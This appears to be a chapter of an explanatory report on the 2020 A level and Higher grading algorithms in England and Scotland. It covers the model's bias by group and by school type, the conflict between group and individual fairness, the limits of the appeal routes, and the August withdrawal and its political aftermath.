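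Ofqual also compared results by sex, ethnicity, first language, special educational needs and free school meals, and found "no evidence" of bias. It tested whether each group's results had changed by more than they normally do from year to year. This was a better test than the earlier one on whole centres, because it included teachers' rankings. The Education Policy Institute, a think tank, had warned in *A level results 2020 analysis* (2020) that biased rankings could harm disadvantaged students.

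Not every group shared in the rise. Among students with special educational needs but no formal statement of them, the share of grades at A or above fell from 23.4% to 22.0%, while it rose from 23.9% to 24.8% for students without such needs. The first group's average GCSE results had barely changed. Ofqual called the drop very small, which is fair for a group with about 17,000 entries, but that does not rule out a real change. For students eligible for free school meals, the share was almost flat at 18.0%, although their GCSE results had slipped.

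Ofqual left maths, the largest A level, out of its main analysis because the exam had changed too recently for a three-year comparison. In a separate analysis of maths, students from deprived areas were 0.05 of a grade behind others with similar GCSEs, compared with 0.09 in 2019. Ofqual had no socio-economic data for about 16% of the entries in its main analysis.

Ofqual's fuller study that autumn reached the same conclusion. Schools Week's *Exams 2020* (2020) reports that the calculated grades would have followed past patterns between groups more closely than the grades students eventually received, so it is hard to argue that the model discriminated against poor students as a group. But the past patterns included any unfairness that already existed in schools and exams, and Ofqual's test could only show that the model hadn't made it much worse.

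### Independent schools and small classes

The other charge of class bias concerned schools. In Ofqual's first figures, the share of grades at A or above rose by 4.7 points at independent schools, which charge fees, by 2.0 at comprehensives, by 1.2 at selective state schools and by 0.3 at sixth-form and further education colleges. The later analysis uses a slightly different set of centres, which puts the independent schools' rise at 5.4 points. It also makes it possible to compare the model with the final grades, 97.8% of which were identical to teachers' grades:

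| Type of school or college | A or above, 2019 (%) | A or above, model (%) | A or above, final grades (%) | All entries lowered (%) | Entries given CAGs alone (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 43.3 | 48.7 | 60.4 | 33.8 | 8.3 |
| Academy | 23.1 | 25.4 | 35.9 | 39.7 | 4.4 |
| Comprehensive | 19.5 | 22.1 | 32.7 | 41.2 | 5.4 |
| Selective state school | 36.0 | 37.3 | 48.7 | 39.1 | 1.9 |
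| Further education college | 12.3 | 13.7 | 23.9 | 45.6 | 5.9 |
| Sixth-form college | 21.9 | 22.0 | 31.5 | 39.8 | 0.6 |

The obvious explanation was the small-entry rule. It gave the smallest groups their teachers' grades and gave slightly larger groups a mix of those grades and the model's. Channel 4 FactCheck's *Did England exam system favour private schools* (2020) quotes estimates that independent schools entered an average of 9.4 students per A level subject, compared with 11 at schools run by local authorities and 33 at sixth-form and further education colleges. Teachers' grades were generous, so being in a small group helped a student.

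Results by subject fit this explanation. The share of grades at A or above rose by 16.5 percentage points in music and 13.3 in German, where small groups are common, but by only 0.5 in psychology and 0.2 in sociology. The charity upReach, quoted in the Tes article *A-level private school subjects see ‘rampant’ inflation*, noted that about 30 times as many students took sociology at sixth-form and further education colleges as at private schools.

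Perhaps the best evidence comes from students who took both maths and further maths. Further maths is harder, and in 2019 only 0.2% of these students got a higher grade in it than in maths. In 2020, 3.1% did, and the share with the same grade in both rose from 26.5% to 39.5%. An unusually strong year group can't easily explain this, because the same students took both subjects. Further maths groups are much smaller, so teachers' grades counted for more in that subject.

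In proportion to their 2019 results, independent schools and comprehensives improved by similar amounts, about 11% and 10%. This fits a simpler explanation that some people offered for the independent schools' gain, that schools with many As gain more of them whenever grades rise. But it doesn't fit selective state schools, which also get many As. Their share rose by only about 3%, and they had few very small groups.

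Small groups probably don't explain the whole gain. Independent schools got CAGs alone for 8.3% of their entries, and their teachers' grades put about 12 points more of their entries at A or above than the model did. Multiplying these figures gives a rise of only about one point, out of a total gain of 5.4. Groups graded on a mixture of CAGs and the model's results must account for some of the rest. FFT Education Datalab (2020) estimated that two fifths of independent schools' entries were in groups of 15 or fewer, but it found the same proportion at state schools run by local authorities. Under Ofqual's formula, a class of more than ten that stayed the same size from year to year also got no benefit. Free schools, which are newer state schools, received CAGs alone for 17% of their entries but improved by only 2.8 points. FFT Education Datalab acknowledged that changes in students' earlier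 results or choice of subjects could also have helped independent schools.

Ofqual told Channel 4 FactCheck that its model "does not distinguish between different types of centres" and so contained no bias. The first part is true, but a rule that never mentions independent schools can still favour them if it depends on something more common in those schools. Most of the students who benefited were at other types of centre, which accounted for about three quarters of the entries that received CAGs alone.

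Tes' *Ofqual missed A-level private school bonus* (2020) reported that Ofqual had not considered the advantage to private schools. But Ofqual had predicted in its technical report that small groups would gain. It discussed this by group size, not school type. Taylor later told MPs that Ofqual had known about the private school advantage.

Channel 4 FactCheck thought Ofqual could have foreseen that exempting very small groups of students from the algorithm would benefit independent schools, but that it had sound statistical reasons for the exemption. One or two unusual past results could have distorted such a group's 2020 grades, including at special schools. That justifies the exemption, but Ofqual could also have published its effect by type of school beforehand.

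### Which comparison to use

Taylor told MPs that standardisation had reduced the advantage of private schools, and his critics said the model had increased it. Both were right about grades at A or above, because the model reduced the lead over academies that teachers' grades would have given independent schools, but left it larger than in 2019, when exams were last held. The lead was 20.2 points in 2019. It would have been about 24.5 points with teachers' grades, and was 23.3 points with the model's grades.

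The model's results should be compared with teachers' grades when deciding whether to use the model or accept every CAG, and with 2019 results when judging whether it met the government's aim of keeping results similar to earlier years. Taylor's claim also fails at C or above, where independent schools led academies by 12.5 percentage points in 2019 and 12.8 under the model, but by only 8.7 in the final grades. Nearly all independent school students already got at least a C, so generous teachers could do little to raise that share.

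A third comparison, of the share of grades lowered, supports the critics. The boards lowered 33.8% of grades at independent schools and 39.8% at sixth-form colleges. Yet the share of grades at A or above fell more at independent schools, by 11.7 percentage points compared with 9.5, because more of their students had grades near the top.

The sixth-form colleges' association instead compared 2020 grades with those of similarly qualified students at the same colleges in earlier years. Tes' *A levels* (2020) reports that the analysis, which covered 65,050 enrolments in 41 subjects, found 12,048 "missing grades", nearly one in five. The colleges were not above their three-year average in any subject. Ofqual's figures show sixth-form colleges slightly above 2019, but that had been a weak year. Across all types of college, Ofqual's figures show 21.6% of grades at A or above in 2018, 20.5% in 2019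 and 20.8% in 2020.

The association was campaigning for its members, and its sample covered just over half of the sector's entries. But its comparison most closely matched the model's purpose, which was to reproduce a centre's record after allowing for its students' earlier results. If its figures are right, generous grading by teachers can't explain the shortfall, because the association compared the model's grades with real results, not CAGs.

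### Two meanings of fairness

All these comparisons concern averages. Madaio, Mayfield and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond "Fairness"*, distinguish two ways computer scientists measure a system's fairness. Measures of group fairness compare how well the system performs for different groups, such as rich and poor students. Measures of individual fairness test whether similar people can expect similar decisions, whatever their group.

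For exam grades, let $T_i$ be the grade student $i$ would have earned and $G_i$ the grade they received, both as numbers. One simple version of group fairness requires the average error to be the same in groups $a$ and $b$:

$$\operatorname{mean}(G_i - T_i \mid i \in a) = \operatorname{mean}(G_i - T_i \mid i \in b)$$

Individual fairness requires two students' grades to be no further apart than their work:

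$$|G_i - G_j| \le d(i, j)$$

where $d(i,j)$ is the difference in quality between the work of students $i$ and $j$, measured in grades. No system with whole grades satisfies this perfectly, since one mark can separate an A from a B. Someone also has to decide what counts as similar work.

Madaio and colleagues cite a proof that several common measures of group fairness cannot all hold at once when groups differ in their underlying results. The English figures contain a simple conflict of this kind. Teachers had raised the most deprived group's results at C or above by more than the least deprived group's, so Ofqual could have cut both groups' results by the same number of points or returned them to the 2019 pattern, but it couldn't do both.

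Nobody knew $T_i$ in 2020, because no exams were held. Ofqual could only check whether each group's grades were about as good as those of similar groups in the past.

### The best student in the school

Suppose Maya is the best chemistry student in a class of 20, at a school where nobody has got an A* in the subject for three years. Her coursework and mock exam are as good as any in the country. Her teachers give her an A* and rank her first.

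Maya is also in the top national group for GCSE results, but under the English model, having one such student instead of an average one isn't enough to earn the class an A*. She gets an A unless the national grade boundary moves in her favour.

Better work could not have raised her grade, because she was already ranked first. Somewhat weaker work would not have lowered it if she had still ranked first. At a neighbouring school where 10% of students usually got an A*, the same work would have earned her one even if she had been ranked second. The two grades break the rule of individual fairness, because the work is identical, so $d$ is zero.

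This mistake barely affects averages. Suppose 20 schools like Maya's have 400 students between them, and she is the only one who would have earned an A*. If the model gives them no A*s, its A* rate is too low by a quarter of a percentage point. If it also gives an undeserved A* to someone elsewhere of the same sex, ethnicity and background as Maya, the two errors cancel out in that demographic group's total, but both students still have the wrong grade.

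A more extreme example shows how little group averages can reveal about individual grades. If the boards knew every student's true grade, sorted students into groups by school, sex, ethnicity and family income, and then shuffled the grades at random within each group, every group would have the right average and the right number of each grade. But a student's own work would no longer affect their grade, and in a group with the national spread of grades, only about one student in five would get the right one.

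The English model was far better than this lottery, because teachers' rankings reflected students' work. But most students' A level work could affect their grades only through their rank, which compared them only with their classmates. The economist Steven Proud describes further effects in *Why have this summer's A-level exam grades caused so much trouble?* (Economics Observatory, 2020). A student who had been ill during their GCSEs could pull down the grades available to everyone in the class. If a teacher thought two students were equally good, the model could give them different grades, because most centres weren't allowed to rank students equally.

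The day before results came out, Halfon (2020), the chair of the Commons Education Committee, described the danger to a pupil with three predicted A*s at a school with weaker past results. Ofqual had studied such students in *Standardisation of grades in general qualifications in summer 2020*. At the September hearing, the MP David Johnston put Ofqual's estimate at about 0.2% of young people, which would be roughly 550 of that year's A level candidates, too few to affect any of Ofqual's group tests. The estimate covers only the clearest cases and leaves out students at the bottom of a class who got a U because students in earlier years had failed.

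### Is it wrong to judge a student by other people's results?

*A-Levels 2020* (2020), published by the higher education think tank HEPI three days before the results, objected that the approach judged students "not on their merits, but on the merits of previous cohorts". This objection applies even to accurate predictions. Suppose a school had gone 30 years without an A*, and a prediction that it would get none this year was almost certain to be right. A student there could still object that her grade was supposed to certify what she had done, but was determined by other students' results.

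Mougan and Brand (2023), in *Kantian Deontology Meets AI Alignment*, give a philosophical basis for this objection. They argue that most fairness measures add up benefits and harms across people, as utilitarians do. Following Immanuel Kant, they hold that each person has a value of their own and that nobody may be used merely as a means to a better total. On this view, one student's undeserved A does not make up for another's undeserved B, even if the errors cancel out in the overall results.

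The usual reply is that all prediction generalises from other people. A teacher who expects an A from a student with 75% in a mock exam relies on how earlier students with similar marks did. Even an exam generalises from a few questions to a whole course. In May, HEPI's *Two and a half cheers for Ofqual’s ‘standardisation model’* (2020) acknowledged that an unusual student might be a victim of the process, but predicted "far fewer victims than in previous years" because exam marking was unreliable. That forecast assumed schools would follow the rules on CAGs and teachers' rankings would be more reliable than exams. The CAGs turned out far too high, and nobody had shown that the rankings were more reliable.

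The reply also leaves out how differently the teacher and the model use evidence. The teacher starts with the student's own mock exam and uses knowledge of other students to interpret it, whereas the model started with other students' results and used the teacher's ranking to allocate them. If Maya had done better in her mock, her teacher could have predicted a higher grade, but the model could not have given her one.

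Taylor gave MPs the example of 1,000 students who each have an 80% chance of an A. In a normal year about 200 of them would miss it in the exam, so a model that keeps standards steady has to give about 200 of them a B. He acknowledged that all 1,000 could reasonably regard themselves as A-grade students. The number of As is the same with or without exams, but in an exam the 200 who miss out are those who wrote weaker answers, while in 2020 they were chosen using statistics and rankings before they had written anything.

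Using teachers' grades (CAGs) without adjustment would also have been unfair to individuals. Students at strict schools would have received lower grades than equally good students at generous ones, and they were no more responsible for their teachers' grading habits than for the results of earlier students. A correction based on statistics about schools can reduce such gaps between equally good students. Anyone who rejected all use of other people's records would have to accept these differences between schools.

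The case for generalising from a school's past results is strongest when comparing how generously schools grade. If a school suddenly submits almost nothing but A*s and As, its past results are good evidence that something is wrong. They are much weaker evidence about which of its students deserve those grades, and weakest about a student unlike any the school has had before. The objection that this is unfair to individuals is strongest when past results decide a grade that no work by the student could have changed, as with Maya's missing A* or an automatic U for the last-ranked student. It is weaker for a typical student in the middle of a large class, since any 2020 grade had to be a prediction, but even that student could fairly expect someone to consider any work she had done.

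Ofqual accepted part of this argument before results day. Taylor told MPs that Ofqual had looked for schools whose CAGs were generally restrained but which had one student far ahead of the rest. It had concluded that only human judgement could settle such cases, and had been exploring with the exam boards how to tell these students on the day that they probably had good grounds for appeal.

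## The appeals planned for summer 2020

Maya, the made-up chemistry student who got an A for A* work, would have found it hard to appeal. Until a week before results day, an appeal in England could challenge little more than whether the exam board had used the right data and applied the formula correctly, and Maya's board had done both. By then Ofqual knew that some students like her would get the wrong grade, and it was relying on appeals to correct those grades.

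### What could be challenged in England

In a normal year, students can dispute a grade on the grounds that the exam board made an administrative error, failed to follow its procedures or exercised academic judgement unreasonably. In his direction of 31 March, Williamson excluded academic judgement as a ground for appeal. According to Oldroyd's summary, he wanted appeals to examine whether the boards had used the right data and applied the process correctly, and not to overturn teachers' judgements.

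Under Ofqual's rules, which took effect in June, only a centre could appeal. It could do so if the exam board had broken its procedures, used incorrect data or issued the wrong result. A centre could also correct its own mistake, such as a mistyped CAG, but it needed evidence of the error and could not simply change its mind. According to Bauckham's evidence to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, Ofqual's board had decided in May to rule out appeals against the operation or outcome of the model, and to let staff who had calculated the grades take part in appeals.

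Students who disagreed with their CAG or their place in the rank order therefore had to persuade their school that it had made an error. If the school refused to appeal, they could challenge the refusal through the school's own procedure. Those who suspected discrimination could complain about it to the school or report it to the exam board as malpractice.

### Why the grounds were so narrow

Ofqual had reasons for this beyond the minister's wishes. A rank order only compares classmates, so a student claiming to be third instead of sixth is claiming to be better than three of them. Judging that claim would have meant comparing all four students' work, and Ofqual had not required schools to produce extra work to support their grades. Ofqual did promise that one student's successful appeal would not lower anyone else's grade.

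Ofqual also looked for evidence that could support an appeal from a school that was improving quickly. In May, Tim Oates of Cambridge Assessment circulated a working paper on the problem, and Ofqual considered further research on using standardised aptitude tests that some schools already gave their pupils. But only about half of schools had the results, and only those with favourable results would appeal. A school that knew its results were favourable might also submit inflated CAGs in the hope of winning an appeal later. Ofqual also decided against allowing appeals based on exceptional circumstances, which its board thought would "create more unfairness than fairness".

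These objections are serious, because the available evidence varied from school to school. But refusing to consider uneven evidence didn't make the grades fairer, and it left the model's errors uncorrected, including those a school could easily have proved.

Ofqual's board became uneasy about this in late July. Two Cambridge Assessment analysts, Tom Bramley and Tim Gill, had worked out ways to search the results of the exam board OCR for grades that seemed harsh. They looked for strong students at schools that had graded cautiously, students ranked first, and students ranked next to each other who had similar CAGs but very different calculated grades. Cambridge Assessment estimated that between 400 and 4,000 OCR candidates were affected, depending on the definition. Michelle Meadows worried that helping only students near the top of the grade scale might be discriminatory.

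The board "reluctantly accepted" that it had no valid way to fix these cases before results day. On 6 August it added a ground of appeal for centres whose 2020 students differed substantially from those in the past data. Exam boards planned to phone centres whose results looked anomalous. But the new ground concerned the spread of grades in a group, and a gap between CAGs and calculated grades was not enough by itself for an appeal. It is unclear whether one exceptional student like Maya would have qualified.

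Ofqual expected between a few hundred and a few thousand outliers out of about 6 million entries. The back-test had implied about 280,000 wrong grades at A level alone. The figures differ so much because outliers are only the grades that look wrong in the data. Most wrong grades would have looked ordinary, such as a B for a student who would have earned an A. Nobody could have found them without looking at the student's work.

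### The promise about mock exams

On the morning of 11 August, with Scotland about to abandon its model, the government told Ofqual that it wanted students to be able to use their mock exam results. Julie Swan, Ofqual's director for general qualifications, listed the problems the same day. Schools ran mocks in many different ways, some teachers marked them harshly to motivate students, private candidates had no mock results, and the plan would not help students who had not taken their mocks seriously.

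The Department for Education announced the policy that night anyway, as part of a "triple lock". Students could accept their calculated grade, appeal to receive a valid mock result or sit an exam in the autumn. Ofqual would have to decide what counted as valid. Williamson signed the formal direction at about 6 pm on 13 August, after students had received their A level results, so the promised right of appeal had no rules for most of that day.

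Ofqual's board approved the policy on 14 August but changed which grade a successful appeal would give. Williamson had directed that the student should receive the mock grade, but Ofqual decided to award the lower of the mock grade and the CAG. A student with a C from the model, a B from the teacher and an A in the mock would have received an A under Williamson's version and a B under Ofqual's. Teachers had usually taken the mock into account when deciding the CAG, so Ofqual saw no reason to let the mock alone override a judgement based on several pieces of evidence.

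On Saturday 15 August Ofqual published its criteria, which covered the form and length of the mock, how much of the course it tested, when and under what conditions students sat it, and how the school marked it. Students without a written mock could use a coursework mark. Williamson and Gibb asked the board to reconsider the cap and withdraw the guidance, and Ofqual withdrew it within hours. On Sunday the board first agreed to drop the cap, then concluded that the whole route was unworkable.

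The policy was badly prepared, but it would have allowed appeals against errors that the earlier grounds did not cover. Maya, who had an A* in her mock and an A* from her teachers, would have got an A*. A last-ranked student with a U could have got a D if they had a D in a properly run mock. The policy would not have helped students whose schools had not held suitable mocks. Ofqual's equality assessment also pointed to students who had missed mocks through illness, and to disabled students whose need for extra time or other help became clear only during the mock. Mike Cresswell, a board member who dissented, expected better-resourced parents and schools to use the policy most.

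### How many appeals there might have been

UCAS had moved its deadline for applicants to meet their offers from 31 August to 7 September. That left 16 working days after A level results day for schools to gather evidence, exam boards to decide appeals and universities to respond. Michelle Donelan, the universities minister, planned to encourage universities to hold places for students who were appealing.

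The boards had lowered about 281,000 of the 718,276 A level grades. Nobody knows how many schools would have appealed, so the table gives the workload under several assumptions. For comparison with an ordinary summer, it includes the workload if students and schools had challenged 4.6% of the 2020 A level entries, the share of grades they challenged in 2025.

| Grades appealed | Number | Per working day |
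|---|---|---|
| All those lowered by more than one grade | 25,175 | 1,600 |
| 4.6% of all A level grades, as in 2025 | 33,000 | 2,100 |
| A quarter of lowered grades | 70,000 | 4,400 |
| Half of lowered grades | 140,000 | 8,800 |
| All lowered grades | 281,000 | 17,600 |

Students would probably have appealed at well above the ordinary rate. Someone who challenges an exam grade is usually hoping an examiner missed something, but every student whose grade was lowered in 2020 already had a teacher's judgement that they deserved better. If a quarter to a half of these students had appealed, the boards would have faced two to four times the usual number of cases. One appeal about past data could cover a whole class, which would have reduced the workload, but an appeal based on mock exam results needed separate evidence for each student.

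GCSE results were due a week later. According to figures that Swan gave the department on 15 August, the model had lowered 237,528 GCSE grades by more than one grade. University deadlines didn't apply to most of those students, but the same exam boards would have had to handle their appeals.

AQA and Pearson, two of the exam boards, warned Ofqual that weekend about the workload. Pearson's Derek Richardson also pointed out that most centres had used mocks or coursework to decide their CAGs, so they would already hold the evidence the new criteria required. Ofqual's board had noted that detailed scrutiny of each case might not be possible. If so, the exam boards would mostly have checked forms, and many students whose schools had filled in the form would have received their CAG a few weeks late.

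### The autumn exams

Students still unhappy with their grades could take an exam, in October for A levels and November for GCSEs, and keep the better grade. Williamson had pressed for this since 18 March, when he told Ofqual's chief regulator that he wanted short exams "ideally in September", according to Oldroyd. This was the only remedy in England that would base the grade on a student's own new work.

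The autumn exams came too late for students to get a university place that year, as officials had foreseen. Places they had missed in August had gone to others. Students would also have had to revise for months without normal teaching, and some might already have left their school. John Jerrim, a member of Ofqual's advisory group, warned that differences in who chose to sit the exams could add to inequality. The exams did give a second chance to students who could wait a year, and they were essential for private candidates who had no grade.

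### Scotland's free appeals

Scotland planned a more generous appeals process, the Post-Certification Review. It was free, and schools could submit evidence of the candidate's work for the SQA to examine. The SQA would prioritise students whose university places depended on the outcome. Priestley found the design technically appropriate, and many teachers thought the guidance on evidence was clear. As in England, though, only a centre could start an appeal.

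The SQA saw these reviews as the last stage of awarding grades, where people would correct errors from the statistical moderation. It had not made this clear to the public, and its guidance used the term "a post-certification review (appeals) service", which Priestley thought made the scheme sound like an ordinary appeal. The SQA had also considered warning schools and students that moderation could produce anomalies, but decided against it to avoid causing them stress. Students therefore took their grades as final on 4 August.

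Schools would have made tens of thousands of appeals. If they had appealed only the 45,454 results that had dropped from a pass to a D or no award, appeals would have averaged more than 1,400 for each of Scotland's 32 local authorities. Some head teachers felt that the SQA was passing its own work on to schools. Priestley thought there would have been far fewer appeals if the SQA had agreed to talks with local authorities.

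After Scotland returned to teachers' estimates on 11 August, students could appeal on the grounds of discrimination or an administrative or procedural error, but no longer on the grounds that their estimate was academically wrong. The SQA held that any award not based on the original estimate would contradict the minister's direction. Schools typically reported only three or four students who had lost out in this way, but these cases caused much conflict. To appeal for a student who alleged discrimination, a school had to accept that it had discriminated, which could expose it to legal action.

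### Can appeals repair a model?

There is a reasonable case for the SQA's plan. If a model gets most grades roughly right, people can spend their limited time on the disputed ones, as they normally do in appeals. Students and teachers also know things about the students' work that no regulator does, and reading a student's coursework is a better way to find a wrong grade than adjusting a formula.

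The plan relied on students to find the errors in their own grades, and it could work only for those whose schools were willing and able to help. It would also have corrected only the grades that were too low, because nobody appeals against a generous grade. The English back-test implied that about 140,000 A level grades would be too low and a similar number too high. If appeals had corrected half of the low ones, about 70,000 grades would have gone up, nearly one in ten of all A level grades.

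The better appeals worked, the more they would therefore have undermined the aim of keeping results similar to earlier years. In a normal year this hardly matters, because only about 1% of grades change. In 2020 ministers couldn't have had both a steady grade distribution and thorough correction of grades that were too low. England's narrow grounds for appeal protected the distribution, whether or not anyone intended that.

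Relying on appeals seems sound when errors are rare, hard for the authority to spot and easy to correct later. The English and Scottish models met none of these conditions well. The regulators expected many errors, could identify some of the worst from their own data, and issued the grades just as universities were deciding whom to accept.

The remedies failed at different points:

| Remedy | Error it could correct | Evidence | Timing |
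|---|---|---|---|
| Data or process appeal, England | Wrong data, or a step misapplied | School and exam board records | Before 7 September, if the boards coped |
| Changed-cohort appeal, England | Past results unlike this year's group | Statistics and other evidence about the group | The same |
| Mock appeal, England, with Ofqual's cap | A grade below both the mock and the CAG | A mock or coursework mark that met the criteria | The same |
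| Autumn exam, England | Any grade that was too low | A new exam | After university places were filled |
| Original review, Scotland | An estimate wrongly lowered | The student's existing work | Priority for university applicants |

For an appeal to correct a wrong grade, its grounds must cover the actual mistake, the student must be able to produce the evidence, and someone must have the power to act on it. Checking the data doesn't help a student whose data were correct but whose grade was still wrong. Even if an English exam board had read Maya's coursework and agreed that it was worth an A*, it could not have awarded one under the June rules. The SQA's reviewers could have set the statistical result aside, which was the main strength of the Scottish scheme.

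Timing was harder to fix, but the authorities could have reviewed grades without waiting for complaints. On 14 August the leaders of three organisations representing schools and their heads asked Ofqual for a systematic review of every result that was more than one grade below the CAG. At A level that meant 25,175 grades, an average of fewer than ten per centre, since at least 2,577 centres entered A level students. Ofqual had fixed the model's final settings on 24 July, which left 13 working days before results day. Schools were on holiday, and Ofqual wanted to keep grades confidential until everyone received them, so even this small review would have been difficult. But the exam boards could have picked out the cases, and students would not have needed to know that they had grounds for appeal.

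## The withdrawal of August 2020 and the explanations offered since

Exam boards issued England's calculated A level grades on Thursday 13 August 2020, and Ofqual withdrew them on the afternoon of Monday 17 August. Ministers, officials and school leaders have disagreed ever since about what went wrong, and in autumn 2025 several of them gave conflicting accounts under oath to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry.

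### From results day to withdrawal

On Thursday 13 August, Boris Johnson, the prime minister, called the results "robust" and "dependable for employers". Scotland had given up its own model two days earlier. MacNamara (2020), the deputy cabinet secretary, wrote in a note to Johnson, *Exam Results 2020*, that criticism in England began with the advantage to independent schools, then moved on to outliers and grades that looked random. Ofqual had published the technical details only that Thursday morning, so outsiders were working out how the model behaved while students were already phoning universities.

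Students protested in Westminster and outside Williamson's constituency office in South Staffordshire (Mellor, 2020, *Ofqual chief quits after exam results U-turn but Williamson is going nowhere*). A BBC News photograph shows the crowd in Parliament Square on Sunday 16 August.

Williamson at first told The Times, for Saturday's paper, that there would be "no U-turn, no change", and complained that Scotland now had rampant grade inflation. But the mock exam appeal, which he had offered to students with harsh grades, failed that weekend. Williamson told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025) that he spent about 72 hours "in desperate negotiations" with Ofqual, at times waiting six hours for a board meeting to end. Meanwhile, officials and advisers met in a "war room" near his office to plan a possible U-turn, according to Schools Week's *How exams survived one of their biggest tests*.

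They had little time, because GCSE results were due on Thursday 20 August.

On Monday Ofqual announced that every student would get the higher of their CAG and their calculated grade, so nobody lost a grade they had already received. In practice this was close to accepting the CAGs as they stood, because the model had raised only 2.2% of A level grades, or about 16,000, above the teacher's. Wales and Northern Ireland abandoned their models the same day.

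It was unclear even then who had made this decision. Williamson first took credit for it and later said that Ofqual was responsible, according to Education Business' *Sally Collier resigns over exams fiasco*. In evidence to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025), Johnson recalled telling Williamson to do "whatever you can do that's fair to kids".

Several people inside government thought Scotland should have been warning enough. MacNamara called it a "dress rehearsal" and blamed the centre of government, as well as the education department, for not acting on it. Schools Week reported that Simon Case, then the senior official in Johnson's office, told the Covid Inquiry it was "very frustrating" to see the same thing happen again. Coles, the head of the United Learning academy trust, told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025) that Ofqual had been convinced its model was better than the Scottish one. He found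 it implausible that the public would prefer Ofqual's model, because Scotland's was more generous. The figures support him, since the SQA had lowered 24% of teachers' estimates and the English boards lowered 39%. Even with the lower figure, the SQA had to abandon its position within a week.

### University places and vocational grades

Universities had filled places on Thursday using grades that changed on Monday. UCAS estimated that week that about 15,000 students rejected by their first-choice university now had the grades to meet its offer. The government lifted its limits on student numbers for that autumn and asked universities to honour their offers, if necessary by holding places until the following year.

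Some of this was unavoidable, because far more students than usual would have met their offers whenever the government accepted CAGs. But the delay made it worse. If ministers and Ofqual had switched to CAGs before 13 August, universities would have known how many students had qualified before they gave spare places to other applicants through Clearing.

The reversal also affected students taking vocational courses, most of whom Ofqual's model had never graded. There were about 14,000 regulated vocational qualifications, according to Oldroyd, assessed in very different ways, and many students had already completed units that counted towards their result. In April Williamson had directed Ofqual to keep these results broadly comparable with previous years, in line with GCSEs and A levels. Once GCSE and A level grades jumped, vocational students were competing for the same college and university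 places with grades set to the old standard.

Pearson, which runs the BTEC vocational qualifications, decided to regrade them. On 19 August, hours before results day, about 200,000 students on level 1 and 2 courses learned that their grades would be late, according to Knowledge (XXG), a mirror of Wikipedia. Pearson also reconsidered grades it had issued the week before for level 3 courses, which are equivalent to A levels.

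### Resignations and the "mutant algorithm"

On 21 August Johnson wrote to two advisers that the education department needed a new permanent secretary (its most senior official) and "better ministers", and that he was thinking of "firing people". He said he was in a "thoroughly homicidal mood", BBC News reported when the Covid Inquiry published the messages. In messages that month, Case called the U-turn "the most awful governing I think I've ever seen".

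Ofqual's board held an emergency meeting on 23 August and discussed Collier's departure without her. Tes' *Ofqual board discussed Collier’s exit in her absence* (2020) reports that the board noted Ofqual would have to "act swiftly" to rebuild its reputation if she resigned. She resigned two days later. In her letter to Williamson, Collier (2020) wrote that the following year's exams would need a "robust, expert independent regulator" and that she should make way for new leadership. She had been due to appear before the Commons Education Committee within days, according to ITV News' *Ofqual chief regulator Sally Collier quits role after A-levels exam results fiasco* (2020). PoliticsHome reported that the committee had promised to ask her and Taylor where responsibility lay and why nobody had identified the problems earlier. Stacey, her temporary replacement, appeared with Taylor instead.

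The day after Collier resigned, the government announced that Jonathan Slater, the education department's permanent secretary, would leave too. Williamson apologised for the distress to students but stayed in office until September 2021. When counsel asked Johnson in 2025 whether he should have dismissed Williamson, he said he saw no point in speculating. In Scotland, Swinney also kept his job after surviving a vote of no confidence. According to Tes, he admitted in 2023 that he had come "incredibly close" to resigning.

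On 26 August 2020 Johnson told pupils at a school in Leicestershire that a "mutant algorithm" had almost derailed their grades. The phrase stuck, but it is misleading because it implies an accident, and the English model did more or less what its designers intended. Ofqual had warned the education department in March that this kind of approach would probably be unfair to some students.

At the Covid Inquiry, Johnson said that "the algorithm plainly was a disaster". Clair Dobbin, the inquiry's lead counsel on children, replied that its whole purpose was to mark grades down when teachers had been too generous. Johnson accepted the point and said the intention had been to stop one abnormal year from devaluing everyone's grades.

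### A badly built model

A week after the withdrawal, MacNamara told Johnson that many of the model's problems were known and "could have been corrected in advance of results day". On this account, the government handled a difficult but feasible job badly. She listed the outliers, the benefit to independent schools and some technical faults. As an example of a "bizarre and indefensible" result, she cited a case from Cambridge Assessment of a student with a D in maths and an A in further maths. She doubted that the education department had understood the algorithm, and noted that Ofqual had shared the technical model and the full data late.

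Coles made this argument most fully. He agreed that teachers' grades needed moderation, but told the Covid Inquiry that Ofqual was "discarding" them instead. Because the model also held national results steady, it "guaranteed equal numbers of winners and losers". Coles thought a better system could have produced more winners and many fewer losers. In April 2020 his trust had proposed helping schools to grade consistently, changing their incentives and checking the quality of their grading. By July, when it was too late for most of that, he wanted Ofqual to use the CAGs alongside the statistics.

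Simply raising grades would not have achieved this. Take 100 grades, of which 60 are right, 20 are one grade too low and 20 are one grade too high, which is close to what Ofqual's back-test implied. If the boards raised a random half of them by one grade, the number that were too low would fall from 20 to 10, but the number that were right would fall from 60 to 40, and 50 would be too high. To leave far fewer students with grades that were too low, without so much inflation, the boards would have had to know which students deserved to go up. CAGs contained some of that information, since a teacher who gives an A to a student with a calculated C may well know something about that student that the calculation missed. But schools had not graded to a common standard, and there were no CAGs from earlier years on which to test how much weight they deserved.

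Some of the faults could have been fixed. The odd results in maths and further maths arose largely from the small-entry rule. On 31 July Tim Oates of Cambridge Assessment wrote to the education department about the 400 to 4,000 OCR candidates who looked like harshly treated outliers. He suggested giving their names to UCAS and the universities so that admissions staff could treat them more sensitively. The department passed this on to Ofqual, but the authorities relied on appeals instead, which MacNamara called "the wrong decision".

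Oates's idea would have taken little effort and helped some of the students with the clearest grievances. But those students received only a small share of the wrong grades that the back-test had implied, and none of the other models Ofqual compared was much more accurate than the one it chose. Bad design explains the results that were hardest to defend in public, but not most of the errors.

### An impossible task

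Williamson has come to think that no version of the model would have worked. He told the Covid Inquiry that it would have been the wrong approach "even with Sir Jon's changes", because people trust the teacher who knows the child, and any change to that teacher's grade would always have seemed unjust.

That is a claim about how people would have reacted. A better argument for the same conclusion is that an exam grade certifies what a student has done, and no formula can determine that unless someone looks at the student's work. Coles had made the statistical part of this argument in his July 2020 letter to Williamson, where he wrote that it is easy to calculate an expected spread of grades for a school, but that results vary too much for this to be accurate in more than a minority of cases.

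The Office for Statistics Regulation, which oversees official statistics in the UK, reviewed all four nations' models in *Ensuring statistical models command public confidence* (2021). It found that the teams had acted with honesty and integrity, but that it was always going to be extremely difficult for a model-based approach to win public confidence. It thought the authorities had placed great faith in a model's ability to predict one grade for each person in each subject while maintaining national standards and not disadvantaging any group. It also found that they had not fully communicated the limits of such predictions.

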